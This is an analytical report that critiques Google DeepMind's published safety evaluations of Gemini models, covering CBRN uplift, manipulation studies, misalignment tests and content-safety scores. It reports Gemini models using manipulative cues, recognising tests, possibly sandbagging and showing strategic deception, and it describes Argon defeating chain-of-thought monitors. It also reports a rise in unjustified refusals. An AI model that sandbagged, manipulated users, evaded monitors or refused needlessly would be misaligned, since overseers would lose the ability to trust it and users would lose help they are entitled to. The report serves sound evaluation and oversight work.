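Google seems to have looked harder for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) than it did for Gemini 3 Pro. The CBRN part of the Argon report has a subsection on it. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran automated checks for sandbagging in every area but reported reading transcripts by hand only in AI research and misalignment.

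### The laboratory trial

When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, its only evidence from laboratory work was a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories. Beginners worked through a biological scenario, some with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others with only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, coordinated the trial and partly funded it.

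Google DeepMind called the preliminary results "a useful signal" but didn't report whether the people with AI had done better. It nevertheless listed the trial among its reasons for thinking that Gemini 3 Pro would not give attackers dangerous help, along with red-teaming, open-ended questions and other outside testing. It did not list the multiple-choice scores, some of which had gone up.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the results of a trial with 153 participants. It is probably the same trial that Google's report describes, but that report came out three months earlier and contains no figures that could confirm this. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet.

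These percentages fit 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 9 percentage points in the completion rate to a rise of about 6. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect, such as AI enabling a third of beginners to finish, but it doesn't rule out AI nearly doubling their chance of success. Counting only people who completed the whole sequence could also hide smaller gains at individual steps.

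The results suggest that a model's strong written answers do not readily translate into success in the laboratory, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. This supports Google's argument for considering real-world harm as well as a model's knowledge. But the trial covered only beginners, while the CCL also includes attackers with moderate resources, who may have some training. The outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro thought it was more useful to trained people than to untrained ones, so a trial with beginners could miss the people AI helps most.

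Applying the result to a later Gemini model also assumes that the newer model wouldn't help beginners much more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Google can't establish this with question-and-answer tests alone, because such tests are an uncertain guide to laboratory work, which is why the trial was run. The assumption is fairly plausible for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released within months of the models in the trial. It is less plausible for 3.7 Flash, whose answers took some experts through both scenarios, and less plausible still for Argon. A second trial with the same tasks, a current model and some participants who have laboratory training would test the assumption directly.

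## Studies of persuasion and manipulation with human participants

Google DeepMind tests for harmful manipulation by having some people talk to a Gemini model whose task is to persuade them, while others read flashcards. It then compares how many people in each group change their minds. Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro both persuaded more people than the flashcards did. This is weak evidence about severe harm, because each participant had only one conversation and little at stake.

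Google tested Gemini 1.0 for persuasion and deception before it had a critical capability level (CCL) for manipulation. Phuong and colleagues reported those tests in 2024, in the same paper as the early hacking tests. Flynn and colleagues announced the CCL in September 2025, after Google had published its main documents on Gemini 2.5. Google then included manipulation results for 2.5 Pro in its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, almost eight months after the public got access to 2.5 Pro.

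The CCL covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind lists economic, physical and psychological harm and damage to democracy among the possible outcomes. Its threat model also includes harm from the process itself, because a manipulator bypasses a person's judgement even if the attempt fails, but the Framework covers only harmful outcomes.

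### The Gemini 3 Pro study

Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They scored their opinion on an assigned topic before and after the conversation or the flashcards. Google also recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

In what Google calls the adversarial condition, which had 421 participants, the company told the chatbot to persuade the user to adopt a particular position and gave it manipulative techniques that it could use but didn't have to. The 189 people in the control group read common arguments for or against a position.

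*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes the method in more detail and reports a much larger set of studies on Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 and exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The flashcards were one-sided too, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. In the British version, people could donate some or all of a £3 bonus to a non-profit the researchers made up.

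Both 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and Google wrote that the results "did not near alert thresholds".

Google does not make clear how many people talked to each model. The groups of 421 and 189 add up to the whole study, but Google describes them as the numbers "for each model" in a comparison of two models. If about half the people who talked to each model changed their minds, the gap between the models would have to be about 7 percentage points to be statistically significant with 421 people per model, or about 10 points if the 421 were split between the models. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore be somewhat more persuasive than 2.5 Pro without the study detecting it.

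### What an odds ratio of 3.6 means

Google reports the chatbot's effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. Suppose 40 out of 100 people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, and 20 out of 100 after reading flashcards. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, in the first group and 20/80, or 0.25, in the second. The odds ratio is 0.67 divided by 0.25, or about 2.7, although only twice as many people changed their minds. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the flashcards.

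In the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for 3 Pro. It tested 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode. Google writes the figure as "3.6x", which is easily misread as 3.6 times as many people. What it means in practice depends on how many flashcard readers changed their minds:

| Changed their minds after flashcards | Changed their minds after the chatbot, at an odds ratio of 3.6 |
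|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 78% |

The card doesn't give the flashcard rate, so readers can't tell which of these rows is closest to the real result. It also gives no margin of error, and the margin could be large. Akbulut and colleagues use two measures of belief change, one for people who initially oppose the position and one for everyone else. If about half of each group in the 3 Pro study initially opposed the position, and 20 per cent of the flashcard readers among them switched sides, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 3.6 would run from roughly 2 to 6.4. A maximum is also likely to be somewhat too high, because chance usually inflates the largest of several uncertain results.

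The odds ratio is based on counts of people and doesn't measure how far they moved. In the larger set of studies, an opponent counts as having switched sides if their score crosses 50, so a move from 49 to 51 is counted but one from 5 to 45 isn't. Because the CCL refers to *substantial* changes in belief, the average movement on the scale would be useful alongside the odds ratio.

Google has not said what odds ratio would set off an alert. If it applies the alert threshold to the maximum, the threshold must be above 3.6. It may be far above, since Google did not consider 3 Pro near it. If flashcards changed 20 per cent of people's minds, even an odds ratio of 10 would mean that the chatbot changed 71 per cent, which most people would consider alarming.

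### How often a model tries and how often it succeeds

Google separates a model's *propensity* to manipulate (how often it tries) from its *efficacy* (how often people change their beliefs or behaviour). It measures propensity by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight kinds of cue, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. They used another language model to count them and checked its results against human ratings.

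Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade someone and when asked only to help a user reach a decision. The report gives no figures for either model. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that the extra cues made 3 Pro more effective, and it based its verdict mainly on efficacy because the CCL concerns misuse.

The larger studies support the idea that using more manipulative cues doesn't reliably influence people more. In one condition, the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to use manipulative cues in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 per cent of its responses contained at least one manipulative cue in the first condition and 8.8 per cent in the second. But the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people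 changed their beliefs or were willing to sign a petition.

One explanation is that people were mostly responding to ordinary arguments. The efficacy measure can't separate good arguments from tricks, so Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". They also cite earlier research that found the amount of factual content in a model's answers was a main source of its persuasiveness. Google's reports and cards call what seems to be much the same measure "manipulative efficacy", which makes an odds ratio of 3.6 sound more sinister than it may be.

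The rise in propensity is still a problem, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a decision should not get appeals to guilt, even ineffective ones. Some of the cues may be legitimate, since an appeal to fear in a policy debate can be hard to tell from a fair warning, but that would not obviously explain an increase from one model to the next. Google said it would keep monitoring the behaviour, but it gave no propensity results in the cards for 3.1 Pro or 3.7 Flash, so readers can't tell from them whether the increase continued.

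*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research group FAR.AI, tested whether models would try to persuade users on plainly harmful topics when told to. Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused, while 2.5 Pro had tried in 35 per cent of cases. GPT 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried in fewer than 10 per cent.

This result is hard to reconcile with an outside test of about 75,000 prompts that, according to Google's summary, found few overtly harmful responses, though the two tests may have used very different prompts. FAR.AI's figures suggest that a malicious user would have had little trouble getting 3 Pro to attempt persuasion, but FAR.AI didn't measure whether the attempts would succeed.

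### From a £3 bonus to severe harm

An experiment with real people has clear advantages over a test in which a chatbot plays the user. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often with simulated users than with real ones, so simulations may be misleading. As in the wet-lab trial, random assignment makes the comparison fair, and 610 people are enough to detect a large average effect in a short conversation.

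The studies are much less informative about the situations the CCL describes. Losing a £3 bonus is far less harmful than losing one's savings, and researchers can't ethically cause harm that serious. The studies measured beliefs shortly after the conversation, and they can't easily show whether the changes last because the researchers then told participants about the deception. They also don't cover people who talk to a chatbot every day for months and tell it about their private lives.

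Some features of the studies probably make the model look more persuasive than it would be in real life. In the policy studies, the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the non-profits were invented. A real user could look up the chatbot's claims or stop replying. People may also be more willing to change their minds about a topic assigned by a researcher than about one they care about. Overall, it is unclear whether the studies overstate or understate the real danger.

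Flashcards are also an easy baseline to outperform. Someone planning to manipulate voters or investors could hire people to do it, and Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which AI models were more persuasive than paid human persuaders. A comparison group that talked to a skilled human would better show how much Gemini adds to what a manipulator can already do.

The behaviours measured in the 610-person study match those in the policy part of the larger project. That project comprised nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. It also covered finance, where people divided a hypothetical sum between two invented funds, and health, where they chose between invented food supplements. The results differed considerably by subject. In the table, the "steered" model was told to use manipulative cues, and "no clear effect" means no statistically significant difference between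 the groups.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew stronger | Both versions beat the flashcards | Both beat the flashcards, and the steered model did best | The unsteered model did worse than the flashcards |
| Switched sides | Both beat the flashcards | Both beat the flashcards | The steered model beat the flashcards and the unsteered model |
| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | Both beat the flashcards | No clear effect | No clear effect |
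| Committed some bonus money | No clear effect | Both beat the flashcards | No clear effect |

In finance, the model got people to commit money based on their new beliefs, which it did not clearly do in policy or health. A verdict based on policy conversations could therefore be wrong about financial fraud.

The researchers also found differences between countries, mostly between India and the other two, and warn that results from one region may not apply in another. The warning is sensible, but their test doesn't show that the chatbot's effect differed between countries. It combined the experimental conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred in each country. People in India might change their answers or donate more or less often regardless of what they had read.

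Google has acknowledged some of these limits. King (2026) notes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in the controlled setting does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". She writes that Google is exploring ethical ways to test higher-stakes conversations, such as those about deeply held personal beliefs, and plans to study audio, video and images.

In the 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind reports that the model has some ability to influence people in one-on-one conversations but remains below the alert threshold. The company also acknowledges that its tests may not draw out the model's full ability and that, without safeguards, malicious users could operate on a large scale.

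Scale affects how to read every odds ratio in these documents. If a model changed the minds of one extra person in a hundred, a study of 610 people would almost certainly miss the effect, but someone who used the model to contact five million people would change 50,000 minds. The CCL is defined by expected harm, which depends on how many people a manipulator can reach as well as how persuasive each conversation is. The human studies measure only persuasiveness, and Google has not explained how its verdicts account for reach. It also doesn't give the number of participants for 3.7 Flash.

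About eleven of the fifteen pages on manipulation in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report assess the model against the CCL. The executive summary, which thezvi quotes, does not list manipulation among the thresholds that Argon might be approaching. The report's section on misuse safeguards covers hacking and CBRN risks in subsections but has none on manipulation, which is consistent with Google's view that the model is well short of the CCL.

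## Tests for misalignment and readings of the model's reasoning

Google DeepMind also tests whether a Gemini model could undermine human control with no malicious user involved. The tests measure situational awareness, which is the ability to work out and use facts about the setting the model runs in, and stealth, which is the ability to get around basic oversight. Google judged Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash too weak in these abilities to pose a serious threat, but it was less sure about Gemini 4 Argon.

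### Why Google tests ability before aims

A misaligned model has aims its developers would not accept. Proving that a model has no such aims is very hard, because a model that had them might behave well whenever people were watching. Google therefore tries to show that the model could not do severe harm even if it had such aims, which is easier.

In the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report, Google DeepMind lists three threats it considers important: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. It relies on the 2025 paper by Phuong and colleagues, which argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to do severe harm in any of these ways. The reasoning goes like this:

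1. Severe harm through sabotage requires both abilities.
2. A model with enough of both would pass most of the test challenges.
3. The model fails most of the challenges for at least one ability.
4. The model therefore can't do severe harm in this way.

The link between the challenges and real sabotage is the hardest part to check. In one stealth challenge, the model works as a customer support agent and can gain by breaking rules, while a separate system makes occasional checks. In one situational-awareness challenge, the model must write a long answer but its settings allow only short ones, so it first has to notice the limit. These are sensible exercises, but real oversight may be laxer than the oversight in a test, so a model that fails the stealth challenges could still go unnoticed in real use.

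### From self-copying to sabotage

During the Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 period, Google tested whether a model could reason about itself (self-reasoning) and copy itself without help (self-proliferation). The later situational-awareness tests are close to the self-reasoning tests, but none of the stealth or situational-awareness tests directly replaces self-proliferation, because the newer threat model is about a model that sabotages work from the inside and doesn't need to escape. In the 2026 Framework, Google DeepMind mentions the risk of a model stealing its own weights, the files that make it run, but only as something its security measures also protect against.

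For the 2.5 generation, Google DeepMind used the heading "deceptive alignment", the term used in version 2 of the Framework. Version 3 replaced it with "misalignment", which Google DeepMind described as covering AI agents that may be misaligned and "can become difficult to control". This scope is broader because an agent can be hard to control without hiding anything.

Most of the detail on the new tests was outside the model cards. The Future of Life Institute counted 45 pages in the paper on stealth and situational awareness and 17 in the whole Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google's researchers tried the challenges on seven models from four developers, including three versions of Gemini 2.5. They concluded that current models could pass two of the five stealth challenges and three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges.

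### Scores that turn into comparisons

Google published counts for Gemini 3 Pro but mostly comparisons for the next two models.

| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro | 3 of 11 challenges | 1 of 4 challenges | CCLs not reached |
| 3.1 Pro | Almost 100% on three challenges, inconsistent on others | Similar to 3 Pro | Below the alert threshold |
| 3.7 Flash | Stronger than 3.1 Pro | Similar to 3.1 Pro | TCL not reached |

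Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth challenges, while older models passed two of five. The scores aren't directly comparable because Google had dropped a challenge. Google DeepMind mentions five stealth challenges when describing the threat model but four when describing the tests, and doesn't explain the difference. If the older models had passed the missing challenge, they too would have scored one of four on the rest. Stealth performance may still have declined somewhat, because 3 Pro did much worse than the 2.5 models on a challenge called Oversight Pattern. It made notable gains on two of the situational-awareness challenges. Google ran all these tests on an earlier, similar version of the model, with 50 attempts at each challenge.

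According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time on three situational-awareness challenges that no other model had solved consistently. The three that 3 Pro solved were therefore probably different ones. If 3.1 Pro could still solve those as well, its total would be six of eleven. Google gives no total, and says only that the model performed inconsistently on the other challenges and was "thus" below the alert threshold.

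That reason is odd because, on Google's own argument, a model needs only basic situational awareness but exceptional stealth. Poor stealth would therefore be a stronger ground for the verdict. The card has no stealth score, only the comparison with 3 Pro, and the 3.7 Flash card compares that model's stealth with 3.1 Pro's. Stealth could rise gradually across models even if each result is "similar" to the last. With only four challenges, passing one more would raise the score by 25 percentage points.

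Google is right to emphasise consistency for stealth, because a model that goes unnoticed in 90 per cent of attempts has only a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 attempts without being caught. Consistency matters less for situational awareness, because a model that misses a clue doesn't expose itself by doing so and may notice the clue next time.

### Reading the model's thoughts

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. If these steps are readable and accurately reflect the model's reasoning, people or programs can monitor them for signs of harmful plans. The Gemini 3 Pro report was Google's first to include a section on how readable these steps are.

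Using two measures from a 2025 paper by Emmons and colleagues, Google DeepMind found that 99.98 per cent of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 per cent appeared informative about the model's output. Neither result was worse than the previous generation's.

These averages are excellent, but Google doesn't report how many transcripts it rated or what tasks they came from. A model would plan sabotage only rarely, and the few transcripts where it did could be among the unreadable ones. The "representative example" Google prints is also very easy. The model had to count how many of five animals swim better than they fly, which it could probably have done without writing out its reasoning. A transcript from a difficult coding task would have been more useful.

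Readable thoughts can also mislead. If developers reward a model for thoughts that look safe, it may learn to write safe-looking thoughts without changing what it does. Google therefore describes how it treated the thoughts in training:

- For supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, it used thoughts generated by reasoning models and none written by hand.
- In reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, it penalised long thoughts to encourage efficiency.
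- It calculated the other rewards without looking at the thoughts, "with some minor exceptions".

Google concludes from this, and from the readability of the transcripts, that the chain of thought accurately reflects the model's reasoning on tasks that require reasoning. The argument is fairly good, and stronger than one based on a readability score alone. But Google doesn't say what the exceptions were, and a small reward can matter if training applies it many times. The penalty on length could also encourage a model to leave out steps.

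### Signs that the model noticed the tests

A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly (sandbagging) or behave better than it would in real use. This problem affects tests for hacking and weapons knowledge as well as tests for misalignment. It grows as models improve, because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness.

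Google read some Gemini 3 Pro transcripts by hand and found several in which the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. In one, it wrote that the task was "likely a test". In another, it noticed an email with the wrong time, attributed the error to the simulation and continued without mentioning it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort its score even without sandbagging. In a challenge with a faulty calculator, the model considered repairing the tool, then reasoned that "usually in these environments" one should stick to the tool provided, because a later check might depend on it. Google doesn't say what the model did next. If it didn't repair the calculator for that reason, a low score would reflect its guess about how the test worked, and it might well have repaired the same tool in a real job.

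Google also searched the model's outputs from training and found at least one case of test awareness. In situations that seemed contradictory, the outputs sometimes became emotional, and one included the line "My trust in reality is fading". Google acknowledges that a model aware of oversight during training may be more likely to sandbag, and says it will keep looking for this.

To address this problem, Google checked for sandbagging and found no examples. One published transcript contains the word, but there the model was considering whether to give up a secret goal that the test had assigned it, and it decided not to. The lack of examples is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how many transcripts Google checked, which Google doesn't report. If it examined 100 at random and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. With 3,000 transcripts, the limit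 would be about 0.1 per cent.

The check also works best if the model's thoughts are honest, because without honest thoughts, deliberate failure looks much like incompetence. The model's low stealth score suggests that it would struggle to hide sandbagging, but the score can't settle the matter alone, because the model might have sandbagged that test as well. The evidence on how Google trained the model's thoughts therefore matters to the other verdicts too, although Google put it in an addendum.

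### What the later cards leave out

The 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash cards give no legibility scores, no account of how Google treated the models' thoughts in training and no results from sandbagging checks. Further training can change how a model writes its thoughts, so the figures for Gemini 3 Pro are weak evidence about these two models.

The omission matters more for 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind writes that the model is "observant enough to correctly assess when it is in a testing environment" but can't get past the test's restrictions. Google DeepMind presents this as a result on situational awareness and doesn't mention that the same ability casts some doubt on the other verdicts in the table, including the one on CBRN weapons. The separate FSF report on Gemini 3.7 may cover this, but someone who reads only the card would not know about the problem.

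### From no rule to a choice of two

Google had no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risk when it released 3 Pro. Google DeepMind said research on misalignment tests was too new, and its summary listed such criteria only for the four other areas of risk. It still recorded "CCL not reached" for misalignment. Its planned safeguards centred on monitoring a model's thoughts for harmful behaviour, but it had not said how it would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Outside testers had found that 3 Pro was prone to strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google argued that severe harm was very unlikely because the model's stealth and situational awareness were low.

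Version 3.1 of the Framework turned the lower of the two misalignment CCLs into a TCL and filled the gap. Under the new rule, Google DeepMind can accept the risk from a model at the TCL if it judges either that safeguards such as monitoring have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. The rule applies to releases outside Google and to high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure.

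This is a clear improvement on having no rule, but it has two drawbacks. Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs, so "TCL not reached" gives readers less information than the verdict on 3.1 Pro, which placed that model below an earlier warning line. A judgement about propensities also depends heavily on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use, and it fails if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. This seems easier for a model than hiding what it can do, which would defeat Google's old argument from inability, because it requires no plan to fail convincingly.

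Argon made these questions more urgent because Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the TCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about four pages to the assessment against that level. It also includes evidence on the chain of thought again, in what Google calls a comprehensive assessment of its transparency.

thezvi reads the results as mixed. He finds Argon's awareness of tests "much higher" than before, with evidence in both directions on how much it affects the results. Argon's thoughts are readable by default, but he reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of them when it has a reason to, at some cost to its performance on hard tasks. That cost supports Google's claim that a model has to reason openly when a task is difficult. It also means that monitoring is less dependable on easier tasks, some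 of which could still be harmful.

Six months before it published the findings on Argon, Google dropped the higher misalignment CCL, which covered models that could get past this kind of monitoring. Defeating a monitor in a test doesn't show that Argon would have reached that level, but Google no longer has a threshold that directly covers this ability.

Google calls this kind of monitoring one of its most effective techniques and says it protects the technique by avoiding "training directly against our monitors" or using their output as a training signal. This practice is welcome, but it doesn't cover everything Google disclosed about 3 Pro. It would allow a penalty on long thoughts, for example. thezvi thinks such direct measures have not done much damage to monitoring so far, and that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure in training.

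He also quotes a transcript in which Argon rejects a deceptive step because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The model did the right thing, but its stated reason was that researchers would find out. Google could test how much this matters by comparing Argon's behaviour in transcripts that do and don't mention a possible test, and publishing both rates.

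## Content-safety and bias scores

Google reports in its model cards whether a Gemini model broke the company's content rules more or less often than an earlier model, but not how often either model did. The cards also lack scores for bias and memorised training data, which Google had covered in its technical reports.

### Gemini 1.0: figures for bias, words for most of the rest

In the Gemini 1.0 technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google covered a wide range of everyday harms but gave few figures.

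| Subject | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches of content policy | Google's own prompts with text, images and video | In words: fewer breaches over time, with the weakest areas named |
| Child safety | Prompts and judgements from Google's specialists | No separate finding in the safety section |
| Stereotypes in text | Public benchmarks BBQ, Winogender and Winobias | Average bias score near 0 on BBQ; accuracy close to 99% on most of the sets |
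| Toxic language | Public benchmark Real Toxicity Prompts | Average score of about 6% |
| Treatment of different groups in images | Public image sets, including Dollar Street and MIAP | In words |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Red-teaming | In words |

The BBQ and toxicity results are absolute rather than relative to an earlier model, and outsiders can run the same benchmarks on other models. Both are easy to misread. BBQ asks questions built around harmful stereotypes, and its score runs from −1 (countering the stereotype) to 1 (reinforcing it). A model that scored 0.3 on questions about age and −0.3 on questions about gender would average zero despite being biased on both.

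The toxicity figure is the average rating that a program gave to the model's continuations of 10,000 harmless openings, so it doesn't mean that 6 per cent of the continuations were toxic. Google took the measurement during pre-training, before it trained the model to follow its safety rules, so the figure is weak evidence about the finished product.

Google's written findings are useful because they identify specific weaknesses. Text answers had the most room for improvement on medical advice and harassment, while answers about videos had the most on hate speech and dangerous content. The models did less well on images from poorer regions and from outside North America and Europe. When prompted, they would also guess things a photo can't show, such as a person's level of education, although Google found no consistent pattern of them doing this more for some groups than others.

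Google also disclosed that early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks (wording that gets a model to ignore its rules) and prompt injections (inputs designed to make it do something unauthorised), and that they complied with requests that promoted violence, self-harm and dangerous substances. Google said it had used the finding to improve later models, but did not report how often the attacks succeeded before or after those improvements.

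For Gemini Advanced, the product built on the largest 1.0 model, Google reported that 164 employees in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations, and that a separate set of evaluations produced over 100,000 ratings. It didn't report how many of these revealed a problem.

### What the cards leave out

By May 2025, Google had reduced most of this to five rows in a table. The 2.5 Pro card reports changes from Gemini 1.5 Pro in text safety, multilingual safety, image safety, tone and instruction following. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, the last row is "unjustified refusals" instead. All five tests are automated and internal, so outsiders cannot run them.

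The text row combines six policies: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. A model could improve on explicit content and get worse on medical advice while its total stayed the same. The 1.0 report at least showed which policies caused the most problems.

The cards have no row for video, bias or toxicity. Google had a good reason to retire the old bias tests, because a benchmark can't show progress when every model scores 99 per cent. Google said in the 1.0 report that it was prioritising new measures that would go beyond binary gender and common stereotypes, but the cards for the main Gemini models from 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash include no such measure.

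The 2.5 technical report still covered some of the missing subjects. Google reported that the models reproduced memorised training text much less often than earlier ones, and that it had observed no personal data in that text. It also reported on the models' resistance to prompt injection. The Gemini 3 cards have no equivalent results.

Google DeepMind lists two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro: vulnerability to jailbreaks and possible deterioration over multi-turn conversations. It says the model is less vulnerable to jailbreaks than 2.5 Pro, but that they remain "an open research problem". Neither risk has a row in the table, so the card gives no figures for them.

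### How to read the five rows

Google DeepMind kept the same rows for the smaller models, for example in its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). The table below gives the changes in percentage points. Lower is better in every column except tone.

| Model and baseline | Text | Multilingual | Image | Tone | Unjustified refusals | Google's summary of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
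| 2.5 Pro (May 2025) vs 1.5 Pro | −8.6 | −1.87 | −2.8 | +7.9 | No row | Fewer violations |
| 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 | +3.7 | Outperforms |
| 3 Flash vs 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 | Outperforms |
| 3.1 Pro vs 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 | −0.08 | Outperforms |
| 3.5 Flash vs 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 | Outperforms |
| 3.6 Flash vs 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 | Outperforms |
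| 3.7 Flash vs 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 | Similar |
| 3.8 Flash vs 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 | Similar |

The plus and minus signs in the older cards are confusing. Google describes the refusals test as measuring a model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which suggests that an increase is an improvement, but it is a regression. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, only the colour of the figure and the note "non-egregious" indicate this. From the 3.6 Flash card on, Google DeepMind prints "Lower is better" or "Higher is better" beside each figure, which is clearer.

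The −10.4 for Gemini 3 Pro means that its rate of violations on the text test was 10.4 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro's. The card gives no way to tell whether the rate fell from, say, 11 per cent to 0.6, which would nearly eliminate the problem, or from 40 per cent to 29.6, which would leave a serious one.

A rate can't fall below zero, so 2.5 Pro must have broken the rules on at least 10.4 per cent of the prompts in this test. Such tests normally use prompts chosen to cause trouble, so the figure doesn't mean that one in ten of its everyday answers was harmful. Six months earlier, Google had described the "violation rates" of 2.5 Pro's first version as "low" on another set of tests, with prompts kept from the developers. Without the rate, readers can't judge what "low" meant.

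The safety and refusals columns are best read together, because a model that refused every request would never break a content rule. Gemini 3 Pro broke the rules less often in text, but its unjustified refusals rose by 3.7 points, so some of its improvement may have come from greater caution. In May 2025, Google had already named excessive refusals as one of 2.5 Pro's two main safety limitations. The result for 3 Flash is more convincing, since violations in text and unjustified refusals both fell.

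### Summaries and rows that don't match

Gemini 3 Pro had more violations than Gemini 2.5 Pro in two of the three safety rows, although Google says it "outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro across both safety and tone". Google's claim is defensible if it refers to the average, because the fall in text violations is much larger than the two increases. But a developer whose app answers questions about users' photos would care most about the image row, where violations rose by 3.1 points.

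The same verb is harder to justify for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Violations rose slightly in text and other languages and fell slightly for images, and no row changed by more than a third of a percentage point. Google doesn't publish the number of prompts or a margin of error. If it used 10,000 prompts and both models broke the rules on about 5 per cent of them, chance alone could easily produce a difference of half a point. Google DeepMind also calls the results "consistent with" those for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes them better.

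The summary for 3.8 Flash is the most misleading. Google DeepMind writes that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly", but the multilingual row shows that the violation rate rose by 5.4 points. If 3.7 Flash had broken the rules on 5 per cent of those prompts, 3.8 Flash would have broken them on 10.4 per cent. Two cards earlier, a fall of 5.45 points in the same row helped support the claim that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor, so it is inconsistent to call a rise of almost the same size slight.

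Google sometimes draws attention to bad results. In the summary of the 3.6 Flash card, it reports the decline in tone and says this doesn't affect the model's overall safety. It has been less open about refusals, which rose in four Flash cards in a row while each summary described them as low. They may well be low, but readers would need the actual refusal rate to confirm it.

### Why the changes can't be added up

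The published change in text safety was −10.4 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro and +0.10 from 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Adding these gives the correct change from 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, −10.3, only if both model cards used the same test, or if the gap between 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro was the same on both versions of it. Google warns in both cards against comparing results across cards.

The sum could be far off if, for example, the first test wrongly flagged many harmless answers and Google then corrected it so that it flagged half as many answers for each model.

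| Violation rate (hypothetical) | First test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 Pro | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 2.4% |

Both published changes would be correct, since 3 Pro is 10.4 points below 2.5 Pro on the first test and 3.1 Pro is 0.1 points above 3 Pro on the revised one. But on the revised test, 3.1 Pro is only 5.1 points below 2.5 Pro, about half the 10.3-point drop you get by adding the published changes. Many other sets of rates fit those changes equally well, so the real rates can't be calculated from them.

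Comparisons within a single model card are more reliable. In May 2025, Google compared two versions of 2.5 Pro with the same version of 1.5 Pro, apparently on the same tests. The text violation rate was 7.0 points lower than for 1.5 Pro in the March version and 8.6 points lower in the May version, so it fell by 1.6 points between the two. Google could allow comparisons over longer periods by running one old model, such as 2.5 Pro, on every new edition of the tests.

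The warning is worded almost identically in card after card, so readers can't tell whether Google rewrote a test between two particular models or removed a few bad prompts, which would hardly affect the comparison.

### Revisions, manual reviews and launch thresholds

Google has sound reasons for revising the tests. It wants the automated rater to produce fewer false positives and false negatives, and it updates the prompts to maintain their balance and quality. Scores from a fixed test would be easier to compare across years, but the test would keep its errors, and developers might gradually tune their models to it.

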